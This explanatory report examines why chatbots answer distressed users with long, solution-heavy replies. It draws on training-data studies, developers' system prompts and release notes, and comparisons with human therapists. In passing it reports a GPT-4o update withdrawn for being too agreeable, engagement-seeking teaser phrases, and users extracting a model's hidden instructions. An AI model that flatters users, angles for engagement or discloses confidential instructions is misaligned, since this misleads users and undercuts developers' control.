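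The best evidence that example replies affect the length of a model's own replies comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of these models at three sizes. Each pair shared the same starting model, training procedure and amount of training, and differed only in the data. One model learned from MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of about 10 million examples in which other models had rewritten many of the answers into longer, step-by-step ones. The other learned from a curated version of that collection. The table shows the results on 20 benchmarks.

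| Model size (parameters) | Average reply, original data | Average reply, curated data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, curated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57 tokens | 32 tokens | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2 billion | 56 tokens | 42 tokens | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion | 60 tokens | 33 tokens | 54.9% | 69.1% |

Replies became 25% to 45% shorter and were right more often. The 2-billion-parameter model's image descriptions became 59% shorter but scored slightly higher for making accurate claims and mentioning the right objects. The developers used no preference data or reinforcement learning at this stage, so the difference in length must come from the training examples.

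It is less clear what about the examples mattered. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper on the same models, says the curation involved removing duplicates, filtering out poor examples, rebalancing the mixture and adding new synthetic examples. The replies may have become shorter because the developers selected short answers, wrote new ones, or did both. The accuracy gain need not come from brevity, since better data could improve accuracy and shorten replies separately. When the researchers compared replies of the same length, the curated models were still about 18 percentage points more accurate.

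DatologyAI, the company behind both papers, sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The benchmarks are also very different from conversation. The 4-billion-parameter model's median reply was three tokens long, which is enough to report a number from a chart. The experiment shows that developers can change the length of replies by changing only the training examples, but it did not test conversations with people in distress or measure advice-giving.

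### Whether the style comes from Reddit and how-to pages

A popular explanation traces the style to an earlier stage of training, the web pages used in pretraining. Quinten Farmer, whose company makes the companion chatbot Tolan, says in Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI chatbots are so unbearably chatty* that chatbots behave like "your typical Reddit commenter", who hides not knowing the answer by writing too much. The only evidence Farmer offers is that the data came from Reddit. Others might blame how-to pages, with their numbered steps.

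Web text surely contributes to the style, because a model that had never read a numbered list would be unlikely to write one. But it probably isn't the main cause, because base models have already learned from web text and mostly don't write like chatbots. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions by giving both the same openings from human-written essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Pangram, the most accurate AI-text detector in the study, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the fine-tuned models'. The base models' text also shared longer runs of words with web text from before 2023.

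The comparison was slightly uneven because the fine-tuned models received their openings in a chat format. When Anand and colleagues repeated the test on three pairs of models without that format, the fine-tuned models' text was still flagged more often, by 31 to 90 percentage points. But a detector responds to many features of a text, which may not include advice. The researchers kept only continuations close to the length of the human originals, so their results can't show where verbosity comes from.

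To find out which stage of training adds the style, the researchers identified a direction in a model's internal activations that separates the model from its base version, then removed that direction as the model wrote. In a version of Tülu 3 trained only with supervised fine-tuning, this cut Pangram's detection rate by 51 to 59 points on essays, stories and abstracts. After DPO, it cut the rate by at most 4 points on the same kinds of text. Olmo 3 showed no such pattern. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning introduces the most stable part of the style. However, the method measures how easily the style can be removed, not how much of it there is. Pangram flagged 99% of the final Tülu 3 model's text, and removing the direction lowered that by only 6 points.

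List formatting fits the web explanation better. In Freeburg's small test, the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 used only 5 Markdown features in its ten essays, compared with 28 for the base version, so fine-tuning reduced Markdown use. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, reports that base models write lists reliably when the prompt includes a few examples, while fine-tuned models need none. Pretraining seems to supply the ability to write lists, and later training strongly affects when the model uses it.

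*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models, including Llama's, may have been trained on other models' output as well as on what people write online. Some of the Markdown in Freeburg's base model could therefore have come from earlier chatbots.

Therabot's first version is a small piece of evidence against the simple form of the Reddit theory. Its developers trained it on forum conversations about mental health, and the reply Jacobson remembers expressed despair and offered no tips. Kumar and colleagues also found that reassurance in Olmo 3 rose mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that it came more from the example replies than from web text.

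To test the popular claim properly, researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, except that one would get other web pages in place of Reddit threads and how-to pages. After identical fine-tuning, both would answer messages in which people only describe a feeling. If the model trained without those pages wrote noticeably shorter replies, used fewer lists or gave less unrequested advice, that would support the claim, at least for whichever of those traits had changed. An easier first step would be to take an older base model whose training data probably included little chatbot text, such as OpenAI's davinci-002, give it the opening of a conversation about a failed test, and count how often it continues with advice.

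## What developers instruct their chatbots to do

Developers also shape replies with written instructions, some for the people who produce training data and others for the system prompt. These instructions are good evidence of what a developer wants, weaker evidence of how the chatbot behaves, and still weaker evidence of why it behaves that way.

### OpenAI's guidance on length and distress

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (May 2024), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives reasons for both longer and shorter replies. OpenAI wants thorough answers that are "informative and educational", and a finished product, such as a complete email, instead of a fragment that the user has to complete. But a long reply may hit a token limit and break off, and redundant text wastes the user's time and the developer's money, since developers generally pay by the token.

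OpenAI doesn't explain how to weigh these considerations, and they suit a request for code or an email better than a message about a bad day. A student who writes about failing a test hasn't asked for a finished product, and a "thorough" reply could easily turn into six pieces of advice.

In a separate passage on mental health, OpenAI says the assistant should give users space to feel heard and understood, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources when relevant. It should not change the subject, leave the conversation or pretend to know what the user is going through. The passage doesn't mention length or practical tips, so a rater who followed the document could reward a long reply for being thorough or a short one for leaving the user room to talk.

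The draft is more definite about layout. By default, the chatbot should use Markdown and a chatty style with clarifying questions when it is talking to a person rather than producing output for a program. OpenAI didn't ask for a numbered list in every reply, and a developer or user can override these defaults.

The document may also have affected training. OpenAI intended to give it to the researchers and data labellers who create data for RLHF. The company had not yet used this draft that way, but had based parts of it on guidance already used for that purpose. A request for thorough replies could therefore have influenced raters' choices, and through them the reward model. The document doesn't show how large any such influence was.

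OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise four revisions to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. In October 2025 the company extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It also added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant, with examples about loneliness and relationship advice. The December revision added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 revision clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering.

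None of the four summaries mentions length, though they do mention unspecified minor edits, so it's unclear from them whether the 2024 wording is still there. The guidance on distress has clearly become more detailed, but the additions described in the notes are mostly about avoiding harm. They don't cover the student's more ordinary case, where the assistant has to choose between offering a study plan and asking what happened.

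### The verbosity setting in GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a setting called verbosity, with the values low, medium (the default) and high. The setting guides how detailed the model's replies are, whereas a token limit cuts a reply off. An explicit request, such as one for a five-paragraph essay, takes priority over the setting.

The setting may be based on a number. Users who got GPT-5 to repeat what looked like hidden instructions reported a line that set "oververbosity" to 3. On this scale, 1 means only the content needed to satisfy the request, and 10 means as much detail as possible, with context and perhaps several examples. According to the reported instructions, the number is a default that any request about length from the user or developer overrides.

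The number is inferred from leaked text, and a model can misreport its own instructions. If it is right, OpenAI was asking for fairly brief replies, so an instruction to write at length is unlikely to explain GPT-5's long ones. But the scale isn't tied to a word count, so the length of a level-3 reply depends on what length the model learned to associate with that level in training.

The setting also controls only one of the four traits. At low verbosity, a model could still give the student six suggestions in six short lines.

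### Changes to ChatGPT's style

OpenAI's release notes show that the company has adjusted ChatGPT's style many times, not always in the same direction. In August 2024 it released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, based on experiments and feedback, but said it couldn't specify exactly how the replies differed. This is direct evidence that OpenAI sometimes chose versions because users liked them, without first identifying which traits they liked.

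In January 2025 GPT-4o began using more emojis. In March it became "slightly more concise and clear", with fewer emojis and fewer levels of Markdown. An update on 25 April made it more proactive and better at "guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Of the changes described in OpenAI's notes, this comes closest to a deliberate move towards solutions, although OpenAI doesn't say it had emotional conversations in mind. Four days later OpenAI withdrew the latest update because the replies were too agreeable.

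A smaller episode in June 2025 suggests that response length can be hard to change without affecting other behavior. OpenAI released a version of o4-mini, a reasoning model, intended to improve the length of its responses, but withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The notes don't reveal whether the replies had become longer or shorter, or whether the change in length caused the increase in flags.

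After an October 2025 update for users in distress, most of the changes to style concerned everyday conversation:

- In January 2026 OpenAI used the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone.
- In February it made the same model's tone more measured, and had it put the most important information first when users asked for advice.
- In March it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, then cut back on teasers such as "If you want…".
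- In May it gave GPT-5.5 Instant "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

The May update came 14 months after OpenAI first reported making GPT-4o more concise, so the problem had either persisted or returned in newer models. The notes run to August 2026 and list no later change to length. OpenAI gives no measurements for any of these changes. On YapBench, GPT-5.2 was briefer than GPT-4o overall, which fits a trend towards brevity, but it was wordier in reply to vague messages.

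### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, so outsiders can compare the exact wording. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, these prompts don't apply when developers use Claude through the API, which lets other software send messages to the model. YapBench's results therefore don't reflect them.

In 2025 Anthropic told Claude to keep a warm, natural tone in emotional, empathetic or advice-driven conversations and to write in sentences or paragraphs instead of lists. This instruction applied both to people who wanted advice and to people who wanted sympathy, and it did not specify whether to offer a solution. Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 to provide emotional support alongside accurate medical or psychological information. Willison connected this second instruction with people's growing use of chatbots as personal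 therapists.

By April 2026, Anthropic still asked for accurate psychological information in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, but no longer mentioned emotional support in that sentence. It asked for focused, concise responses that wouldn't overwhelm the user. It also told Claude to attempt a request even when minor details were missing, because the person usually doesn't want "to be interviewed first".

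In the April prompt, Anthropic also told Claude not to use reflective listening in a way that "reinforces or amplifies negative experiences or emotions". Reflective listening is a counselling technique in which the listener restates what a person has said or felt, to show understanding and invite them to say more. The instruction doesn't ban the technique. Agreeing with the student that they have ruined their life would clearly violate it, but saying "you sound disappointed" probably wouldn't.

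Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a translated documentation page with the prompt in English, shows that the company dropped its general request for brevity in June. The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) restored it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three versions of the prompt for another model, from July, October and November. The table compares the prompts' instructions on style.

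| Prompt | Brevity in general | Lists | Questions | Warning about reflective listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April | Yes | Only if requested or essential | At most one, after addressing the query | Yes |
| Fable 5, June | No, but casual replies can be short | Only if requested or essential | At most one, after addressing the query | Yes |
| Opus 5, July | Yes | If requested or helpful | At most one, after addressing the query | No |
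| Fable 5.1, September | Yes | If requested or helpful, but no formatting in emotional chats | After addressing the query | Yes |
| Opus 5, October | Yes | If requested or helpful | At most one, after addressing the query | Yes |

The November prompt for Opus 5 matches the October one on all four points.

In September Anthropic also explained that Claude should avoid formatting in emotional conversations because any formatting makes a reply feel more formal and professional. It told Claude that it could spread an answer over several replies. The student could then get a sentence or two of sympathy first and a study plan later, if they wanted one.

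### How instructions could favour advice over questions

Several of these instructions discourage long replies, but some could also make Claude more likely to offer a solution. For example, the rule about addressing a query before asking for clarification makes sense for a request to write a cover letter, because the user can correct a first draft more easily than answer five questions. But if Claude treated "I'm going through a tough time after failing a test" as an incomplete request for help, it would probably give advice before asking, as GPT-4.5 did, whether the student wanted to talk or needed a distraction.

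A model might instead detect that the student hasn't made a request, in which case the rule wouldn't apply. In the Opus 5 prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to know "when to focus on emotions or practicalities", but doesn't explain how to tell. Anthropic also asks for specific, relevant questions and real curiosity. When someone is in distress, it wants Claude to put their wellbeing ahead of completing the task as asked. Together, these instructions readily allow a reply without advice.

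The October version of the Opus 5 prompt leaves Claude a little less room for reflective listening. Anthropic added a general instruction not to quote or paraphrase the user's messages unless asked, because doing so can seem rude, but paraphrasing is basic to reflective listening. Anthropic also restored the warning about reflective listening and an instruction to express concern directly and offer resources, rather than ask safety assessment questions, if Claude suspects a mental health crisis. Each instruction has a plausible purpose, but together they make it harder for Claude to keep someone talking by restating their words or asking about their safety.

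A model told to be brief might drop the six tips, or it might keep them and drop the sympathy. In the September prompt, Anthropic told Claude that every word should add something different and that clichés typically add no meaning. "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" is close to a cliché, so a model that followed the rule literally might leave it out. Such a literal reading is plausible because Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers that the model follows instructions well enough for a brief one to steer most behaviours.

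This is an inference from the instructions' wording, not evidence of what Claude does. Outsiders could test it through the API by sending the same emotional messages with and without one of these instructions, then counting the suggestions and questions in the replies.

### Habits behind the instructions

An instruction against a habit usually suggests that the developer has seen the habit. Drew Breunig, who writes about how developers instruct models, makes this point in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) about a different line in the prompt, which told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig describes the line as a quick fix for overused words that Anthropic either found hard to train out or noticed too late.

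In its advice to developers, Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 "can elaborate beyond what the task needs" when nobody steers it, especially at settings that make the model work harder. It might survey options it won't pursue or explain root causes at length. This confirms that the model had a habit of giving long replies, at least in the technical work that the advice mainly concerns. It doesn't show whether the habit came from example replies, raters, the reward model or the training algorithm.

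An instruction may also not work as intended. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. Breunig partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. That could be true of Fable 5, but the July prompt for Opus 5 already allowed lists wherever they helped, so it can't be the whole explanation. If Breunig's description is accurate, the models dropped the bullets but still wrote lists of points. A reply to the student could likewise lose its numbering and still contain six pieces of advice.

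Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic reports that changes to the system prompt largely fixed the problem. This supports the idea that a prompt can change how a chatbot responds to people in distress, but it doesn't show that asking for brevity makes replies shorter, or that shorter replies contain less advice.

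The published prompts are also incomplete. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, and the answer included rules that weren't in the published text. According to that answer, the rules came from additional blocks of instructions for tools, memory, search and other features. A model's account of its own instructions isn't fully reliable, but the published prompts themselves list six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send during a conversation, including one for long conversations, without giving their wording. A long emotional conversation might therefore include instructions that outsiders can't read.

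### Commercial motives

Many people suspect that chatbots ramble because their makers charge by the token. Makers do have this incentive when customers use the API. Anthropic's *Build frontier agents on the Claude Platform* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and for every model on the page an output token costs five times as much as an input token. At that price, a 260-word reply (roughly 350 tokens) would cost about 1.4 cents and a 50-word reply about 0.3 cents, a difference of about $11,000 per million replies.

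But customers also see the bill, and they can switch to another developer. In the 2024 Model Spec, OpenAI favored shorter replies partly because long ones can waste developers' money. Anthropic uses brevity to sell its models. Its platform page includes an endorsement from Box, a company that stores and manages business files, which found Claude Opus 5.5's answers 40% less verbose than Opus 5's and no less accurate. A finance customer praises shorter answers and about 60% fewer output tokens. Because Anthropic selected these endorsements, they are good evidence that it expects buyers to want fewer tokens, but they don't reliably show how the models perform on average.

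The incentive is different in a chatbot app, where people typically pay a fixed subscription or nothing. An extra paragraph uses computing power without bringing in more money, so the developer has a reason to keep replies short. This follows from how the apps charge, but neither company states in its documents what a long answer costs to serve or cites that cost as a reason for changing the style.

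User satisfaction is the best-documented motive. OpenAI reports that it chose the August 2024 version of GPT-4o partly because users tended to prefer it, and that user feedback shaped the changes to tone in March 2026. In January 2026 it reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking before it answered, after observing that users preferred faster responses, though this didn't necessarily change the length of the visible reply. Satisfaction could favour long replies if people choose thorough-looking ones in side-by-side comparisons, or short replies if people tire of reading long ones every day. OpenAI's repeated promises of more concise replies suggest that this fatigue matters, but the notes don't include the underlying data.

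Engagement, meaning how much people use a product and how often they return, is harder to assess. In the June prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic told Claude not to encourage over-reliance, ask people to keep talking, or repeat that it was willing to continue. By September the company had removed this passage. Breunig offers two guesses as to why, and would like to see the data. The instruction might have made conversations end too abruptly, or it might have reduced use and made customers less likely to stay.

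The prompts give some reason to doubt the second guess. In September Anthropic kept a different instruction, which tells Claude to respect a user's wish to end the conversation and not try to elicit another turn. The passage it removed was also absent from the April prompt for Opus 4.7, so it may not have been a long-standing safeguard. A commercial motive is still possible, but the deletion alone is weak evidence for one.

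A company seeking engagement wouldn't necessarily want long, solution-focused replies, because a complete set of tips gives the student a reason to close the app. A short reply that ends with a question invites another message. The teaser phrases that OpenAI reduced in March 2026 look more like an attempt to increase engagement than a numbered study plan does. But even those phrases could have arisen because raters liked offers of further help, without anyone at the company trying to keep people talking.

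## Comparisons of chatbots with therapists and counsellors

GPT-4o's six tips for the student who failed a test might have been what the student needed, or might have come too soon. Therapists and counsellors have firm views about when to give advice, and several research teams have compared their replies with those of chatbots.

### Why therapists often hold back advice

Many counselling courses teach helping skills in a sequence. In the psychologist Clara Hill's version, which Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Move by Move*, the helper first explores what the client thinks and feels, then helps the client gain insight, and only then turns to action. Liu and colleagues adapted this sequence for the everyday emotional support that friends give, changing the stages to exploration, comforting and action. They also published a set of support conversations with each supporter's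 turn labelled by strategy. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) sorted samples of these conversations by stage. The table shows how often the human supporters used some of the strategies.

| Strategy | Exploration | Comforting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 24.8% | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Restating or reflecting | 33.6% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
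| Affirmation and reassurance | 7.6% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Suggestions | 8.4% | 8.5% | 24.4% |

Early on, the supporters made suggestions in only about one turn in twelve. Kang and colleagues note that conversations don't always follow the three stages in order.

Motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are undecided about a change such as drinking less, is stricter about advice. Its practitioners learn to resist the "righting reflex", the urge to fix a client's problem, because an undecided person often answers an argument for change with an argument against it. They can still give advice if they ask first. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) explains that the standard scheme for coding these sessions has separate labels for persuading and persuading with permission. *Rolling With Resistance*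 (2026) uses a scale that gives directive advice without permission the lowest score for attunement to the client, the same as arguing or moralising. GPT-4.5 came close to asking permission when it asked the student whether they wanted to talk or needed a distraction.

Therapists have several reasons to wait before offering solutions. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that solving a client's problem before showing empathy may harm the relationship between client and therapist. Therapists interviewed for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) said that a helper who hasn't asked enough questions may suggest something that can't work in the client's family or culture. They also said that people are more likely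 to believe a conclusion they have reached themselves.

Therapists offer solutions much more readily in some types of therapy. In problem-solving therapy, the client and therapist define a problem, list possible solutions and choose one to try. In cognitive behavioural therapy, the client practises skills and the therapist provides psychoeducation, explaining symptoms, coping strategies or how a treatment works. A therapist of either kind might well help the student draw up a study plan, though probably not in the first reply.

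### Advice in simulated therapy sessions

Chiu and colleagues developed BOLT, a method for comparing what language models and human therapists do in a session. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

For the human side, they used 259 transcripts of motivational interviewing from public videos. Earlier researchers had labelled 155 of the sessions high quality and 104 low quality. Chiu and colleagues told each model to act as a professional therapist. In one set-up the model wrote the next turn in a real session, and in the other it held a conversation of up to 20 turns with a client played by GPT-4. A GPT-based classifier then checked each therapist turn for 13 behaviours:

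- reflections on the client's needs, emotions, values, conflicts or strengths, or on the consequences of what the client does
- questions about experiences, perspectives or emotions
- problem-solving and planning
- normalising, which here includes validation and reassurance
- psychoeducation

The table shows each model's difference from the average human session, in percentage points. A dash means the researchers did not report the same pattern for that model.

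| Behaviour | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving, overall | +31.9 | +23.1 | +19.9 | +8.5 |
| Problem-solving after the client shares a negative emotion | +18.1 | +16.6 | +14.2 | – |
| Questions about experiences | −14.2 | −12.9 | – | −3.2 |
| Questions about emotions | −9.5 | −9.8 | −2.8 | – |
| Reflections on emotions | +3.4 | +7.9 | +4.4 | +4.0 |

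Low-quality therapists also offered more problem-solving than average, but only by 4.6 points. All four models exceeded them, some by a wide margin and others by less. Three of the models also gave more advice than human therapists did just after a client had shared a negative emotion. This gap was smaller than the overall one, so the models' extra advice was not concentrated at those moments.

The models reflected on clients' needs and strengths more often than low-quality therapists, and even more often than high-quality ones. The researchers doubt that so much reflection is desirable.

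Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models often resemble low-quality therapists. The results for advice and questions fit that conclusion, but the overall results are more even. The comparisons covered how often each behaviour occurred, when it first appeared and how it varied with what the client said. GPT-4 was closer to high-quality therapy on 33.7% of them and closer to low-quality therapy on 32.1%, with the rest uncertain. Both Llama models were also slightly or clearly closer to high-quality therapy overall, and only GPT-3.5 was closer to low-quality therapy.

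The quality labels also partly determine the result, because the earlier researchers judged the sessions by the principles of motivational interviewing, which discourages unrequested advice. A session full of advice was therefore likely to be labelled low quality. The comparison with the average session is less circular. Chiu and colleagues got similar results on a second collection of 212 transcripts that included other kinds of therapy.

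Reply length may explain some of the gap. The human sessions were spoken, and a written reply of several sentences has room for more behaviours than a short spoken turn. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did more problem-solving, normalising, psychoeducation and reflecting on emotions than the average therapist, as one would expect from longer turns. But they also asked fewer questions, which longer turns can't explain.

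The classifier was far from perfect, scoring 57.7 out of 100 on a measure that weights each behaviour equally, compared with 14.1 for random guessing. A separate word count showed more language about goals, planning and problem-solving in the models' replies, so the excess of advice is probably real even if the percentages are rough.

Kang and colleagues showed GPT-4, ChatGPT and several open models part of a support conversation and asked them to choose a strategy for the next turn. A choice counted as correct if it matched what the human supporter had done. Most models did better in the comforting or action stage than in the exploration stage. GPT-4 had the highest overall score but tended not to choose the exploration strategies, which are mainly questions and restatements.

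The researchers measured these preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, comparing strategies instead of replies. A strategy gained strength when a language model chose it where the human supporter had used a different one. The researchers scaled the strengths to average 1 and took their standard deviation as the language model's preference bias, which would be zero if the model preferred no strategy over another. The bias was 1.38 for ChatGPT and 0.47 for the largest Llama 2 model.

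Different models favoured different strategies, so these results don't show that language models in general prefer giving advice, but they do suggest that exploration was a common weak point. Agreement with the human supporters was also low for every method the researchers tried, perhaps because more than one strategy was often reasonable. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reduce the bias towards particular strategies, but still describe it as considerable.

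### Therapists and chatbots answering the same messages

Scholich and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing text with speech by having therapists type their replies. They wrote two scenarios, each with five or six messages from an imaginary client. In the first, the client was caught between a partner and their parents. In the second, the client described depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts.

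Seventeen licensed therapists, with 3 to 49 years of experience, and seven chatbots answered the messages. The chatbots, in the versions available in May 2024, were three general assistants (GPT-4, Gemini and Claude), two companion chatbots (Replika and Pi) and two from platforms where users create characters. Two raters labelled the techniques in each reply. The table gives the averages over both scenarios.

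| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests for the client to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The differences in length, questions and suggestions were large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few participants. The difference in sympathy could easily have been due to chance.

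The raters apparently recorded whether a message contained a suggestion, not how many it contained, so a list of six tips would count once. If so, the chatbots offered advice in about two-thirds of their replies and the therapists in about a quarter. The therapists did give advice, but less often than the chatbots, and they asked about twice as many questions.

The therapists then read the replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika and commented aloud. They praised all three for validating and reflecting the client's feelings, but every therapist noticed how much advice the chatbots gave. One compared Replika's directive tone to that of a trainee who wants to help. Another said ChatGPT's advice to relax and eat properly was generic and dismissive. A third thought Replika's suggestions were good but would have phrased them as questions, for example by asking whether the client had "considered sharing"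 with the family what makes the girlfriend a good match.

The therapists found the shorter replies from Pi and Replika more conversational than ChatGPT's, but complained that both chatbots supplied solutions instead of helping the client find them. Shortening a chatbot's replies would therefore not necessarily stop it from supplying solutions.

In the suicide scenario, the therapists wanted the chatbots to be more directive. They said that in an emergency they would ask bluntly about plans and means and insist on getting help, whereas the chatbots encouraged the client to reach out. Three of the seven chatbots gave a specific phone number. The therapists put ChatGPT first of the three they ranked in this scenario. It had received the fewest points in the family scenario, but the differences there could have been due to chance.

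The therapists knew they were reading chatbots' replies, though not which chatbot had written each one. Knowing the replies came from chatbots could have made them harsher about tone or generic advice, but it couldn't have affected the counts of questions and suggestions in their own replies, which they had written first.

Moylan and Doherty (2025) also asked professionals to judge chatbots, in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, but their study is weaker evidence. Its eight participants were two trainee psychotherapists, two assistant psychologists, two crisis-line volunteers, a social worker and a social care worker, and they averaged 1.9 years of experience. In mid-2023, each played a typical client in conversations with Replika and with Wysa, a mental health chatbot that relied partly on scripted exercises.

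Participants often called the replies generic. One of the assistant psychologists found Wysa's guidance on managing moods and controlling emotions "too instructional". When the social worker told Wysa about being abused, it suggested a grounding exercise, a technique for calming down by focusing on the present. Replika suggested a video game after the same participant said they had no family or friends.

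Some participants also disliked Wysa's attempts to reflect their words, because the repetition came across as a failure to listen. One had said twice that they were struggling, and Wysa repeated the same thing back. Replacing advice with mechanical reflection would probably not have satisfied these participants.

### Models of 2026

Two studies of recent models partly conflict. Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. They gave each model a prompt written with clinicians and had it write the next turn in transcripts of real therapy, mostly cognitive behavioural therapy. A classifier labelled each turn with one or more of ten "moves", such as inquiry, shared understanding (which includes reflection and validation) and action planning. The classifier agreed only moderately with five psychologists,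 but about as well as they agreed with one another.

The models asked far more questions than the human therapists and mostly neglected psychoeducation. Chiu and colleagues had found the reverse for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In many cases, the client had given enough detail and the human therapist moved on to something practical, but the model kept asking about the same topic.

When the models led whole sessions with a simulated client, GPT 5.6 Terra asked about half as many questions, reflected three times as often and gave much more psychoeducation. Unlike the other two models, it also planned actions often. It therefore still seems to move to solutions, at least when no human therapist has set the direction of the session.

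Newer training may have changed the models' behaviour, but so might the prompt. Chiu and colleagues used a short one based on Reddit users' reports. The human standard for comparison also changed. Cognitive behavioural therapists teach and plan more than motivational interviewers are supposed to, so the same model could look too hesitant beside the therapists and too directive beside the interviewers.

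Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report the older complaint again in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*. A rupture is a moment when the relationship between client and therapist becomes strained, for example because the client feels misunderstood or rejects a suggestion. The researchers wrote 21 short chatbot conversations that had reached a rupture. They asked ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 to choose one of ten standard repair strategies and write the next reply. Twenty-two clinicians and trainees described what they would do, then rated the models' replies.

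The average rating was 2.99 out of 5, with no reliable difference between the models. The most common criticism was that the replies moved too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. One participant said that in one scenario the chatbot was still pushing its own plan when the client clearly wanted to explain the background.

However, the models differed in how often they chose directive strategies. Gemini chose to change the task or goal in 11 of the 21 scenarios, but ChatGPT mostly chose to validate the client's defensiveness or invite the client to talk about their thoughts and feelings. Some of the clinicians' dissatisfaction may therefore come from how the models carried out their strategies rather than which ones they chose.

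The task also put the models at a disadvantage. Each model was limited to one strategy and one reply, while the clinicians could describe validating, asking, explaining and adjusting over several turns. Several clinicians thought the models' replies were reasonable first steps. Nobody rated clinicians' replies in the same way, so it isn't clear how far below a human reply 2.99 is.

These studies suggest that the pattern has weakened but not disappeared. Some current models ask plenty of questions when a developer tells them to act as clinicians, but clinicians still find that the models rush to solutions at difficult moments. *MIThinker* (2026) reports that general-purpose reasoning before replying isn't enough on its own to make a model follow motivational interviewing, and may make its replies too wordy. In Qi's tests, GPT-5.4 gave minimal responses only when the prompt asked for them.

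Neither 2026 study tested a chatbot as most people use it, with no instruction to behave like a therapist. By default, Claude or ChatGPT could give the student quite a different mix of questions and advice.

### Scripted clients and the therapist's standard

In the study by Scholich and colleagues, the client's next message was the same whatever the reply had been. A therapist who asked how long the couple had been together would not get an answer. This made the comparison fair, because everyone replied to the same messages, but it removed the main benefit of asking questions, which is being able to fit later advice to the answers.

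*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than human role-players, and that this changed how the counsellors behaved. A client who explains everything at once leaves less to explore, which might be one reason GPT 5.6 Terra asked fewer questions of simulated clients, though Baldo and colleagues didn't test this.

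It is also unclear whether a general chatbot should behave like a therapist. A therapist usually has most of an hour and can return to a problem the following week. Someone who writes to a chatbot may send one message and leave, and so may never see advice that the chatbot saves for later. Scholich and colleagues note that general assistants are designed to provide information and solutions, which is a different role from a therapist's.

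Chatbots can look too cautious by another standard. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four language models with the highest-scoring human answers to 11,565 posts in online advice communities. When one person described a partner who tracked their location and restricted their friendships, the top human answer called it abuse and told them to leave. The model asked whether they had tried an open conversation about how the behaviour made them feel. This was still a suggestion, but it was far less forceful and, in this case, probably worse.

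These comparisons show that chatbots depart from recommended practice, but none measured whether clients felt better or worse afterwards, so they don't show that early advice is harmful. The missing phone numbers in the suicide scenario are a more direct safety concern, though in that scenario the therapists objected that the chatbots gave too little direction.

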